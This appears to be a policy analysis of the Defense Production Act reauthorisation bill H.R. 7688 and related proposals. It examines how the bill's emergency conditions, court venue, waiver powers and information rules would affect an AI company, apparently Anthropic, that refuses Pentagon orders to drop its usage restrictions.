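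Ending an emergency is much harder than declaring one. Congress can pass a joint resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Judges are also reluctant to decide whether an emergency is real. When the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, it ruled on what the emergency statute allowed him to do, not on whether there was an emergency.

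Americans for Prosperity, a small-government campaign group, complains that presidents increasingly use emergency powers to deal with long-standing policy failures and impose their preferences. If so, a condition that depends on the president's own declaration is a weak limit.

The bill would still have some effect, because a president would have to use the powers "to address" the emergency. An emergency over energy supplies might justify moving electricity or chips, but it would hardly justify removing a ban on mass surveillance from an AI contract. For that, the president would probably have to declare a new emergency about AI or military readiness, and sign it himself. A defence secretary could then credibly threaten to use the Act only if the president was willing to defend its use publicly.

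### A different court and fewer protections

Two less prominent parts of H.R. 7688 could matter more to an AI company than the emergency condition, and both would favour the government.

The first is the bill's rule that a company could challenge an action under the Act only in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic lost there in 2026 but won almost completely before a trial court in California. The two cases involved different statutes, so the choice of court does not explain the whole difference, but the most relevant recent precedent in the D.C. Circuit is unfavourable to companies. A challenge would also start in an appeals court, without a trial judge to sort out disputed facts first.

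The case for the rule is that a single court could prevent conflicting decisions about the same order, and that its judges would become familiar with a rarely litigated law. A company could also refuse an order and defend itself wherever the government sued, since the rule covers only actions that challenge the government. But the company would then risk prosecution, with a fine ten times higher and the same possible year in prison.

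The second part would let the head of any agency with Title I powers "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. The bill takes its definition of critical technologies from the Act's foreign-investment section, which includes emerging technologies that the Commerce Department controls for export. A frontier model could qualify, particularly since Commerce relied partly on its power over emerging technology when it restricted Fable in June.

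Commerce regulations let a supplier insist on its usual terms of sale or refuse to supply something it does not make. If Congress let officials waive rules to expedite purchases, an official could argue that these regulations slow procurement and waive them. The company would reply that a power to expedite a purchase covers deadlines and paperwork, not the seller's right to refuse. Commerce can already withdraw these grounds for refusal for a particular order, but the change would give the government a statutory basis for overriding them, which its argument has lacked.

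The bill would give companies more protection from demands for information. Section 705 now covers information "necessary or appropriate" for administering or enforcing the Act, and the bill would limit it to information that is necessary. That would make a standing rule like Biden's reporting requirement easier to challenge. The bill would also forbid officials to use the section to obtain sensitive personal information, which would help a company resist a demand for its users' conversations.

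### Proposals aimed at AI companies

Democrats in both chambers began preparing a response within days of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, offered the most direct response, an amendment to H.R. 7688 that would have forbidden agencies to blacklist companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens.

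The Financial Services Committee rejected the amendment 25 to 16 on March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026). Liccardo argued that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for seeking reasonable guardrails. An opponent, quoted in Briefly's copy of the article, replied that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI and should not "jam it into this amendment".

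The amendment would have helped Anthropic against blacklisting, the threat Hegseth carried out, but not against his threat to use the Act. An agency that may not blacklist a company for refusing could still send it a rated order. Anthropic might not have been fully protected from blacklisting either. Mass surveillance of Americans plainly could harm US citizens, but a fully autonomous weapon used abroad might harm only foreigners, so the Pentagon could have argued that the amendment did not protect Anthropic's restriction on such weapons.

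Representative Stephen Lynch's *DPA Emerging Technology Act of 2026*, H.R. 8053, is more modest. It would set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, much like the one in H.R. 7688. The House referred it to the Financial Services Committee on March 24. The subcommittee might recommend clearer rules for AI, but it would not change what officials can order.

### What wording would settle the dispute

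None of these proposals would settle whether the government can order a model without its usage policy, or a model that the company has never made. H.R. 7688 keeps the two phrases the government would rely on. The president could still send orders to "any person" he finds "capable" of filling them, and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary.

Congress could settle the dispute over new products fairly easily. It could write Commerce's existing rule into the statute, so that a company had to accept orders only for things it already supplied. Officials could not then waive the rule, and an order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would fail. If Congress wanted the opposite result, it could copy the wording of section 18, which covers facilities that a company can readily convert. The government could then order new products in a crisis, for example if a war cut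 off an essential supply.

Usage policies are harder to write into the law. If Congress defined a supplier's regular terms of sale to include restrictions on use, Anthropic would have been entitled to refuse an order that didn't accept its restrictions. But a steelmaker could then avoid a wartime order by adding a clause against using its steel in tanks. If Congress limited the definition to price, payment and delivery, both companies would have to fill their orders.

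As a compromise, Congress could protect only restrictions that a company had applied to all its military customers for some time before the order. Anthropic's two restrictions would have qualified, since they had been in place from the beginning, but a clause that the steelmaker added after war broke out would not. Congress would still have to decide whether the president could override an established restriction in an emergency. If he could declare the emergency himself, the protection would be weakest in the disputes where a company was most likely to need it.

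The five-year extension in H.R. 7688 would make Congress less likely to settle these questions soon. Congress could still amend the Act at any time, but it would not have to revisit it until 2031. Short extensions are inconvenient for companies and officials, but each one gives Congress another chance to clarify how the Act applies to AI.
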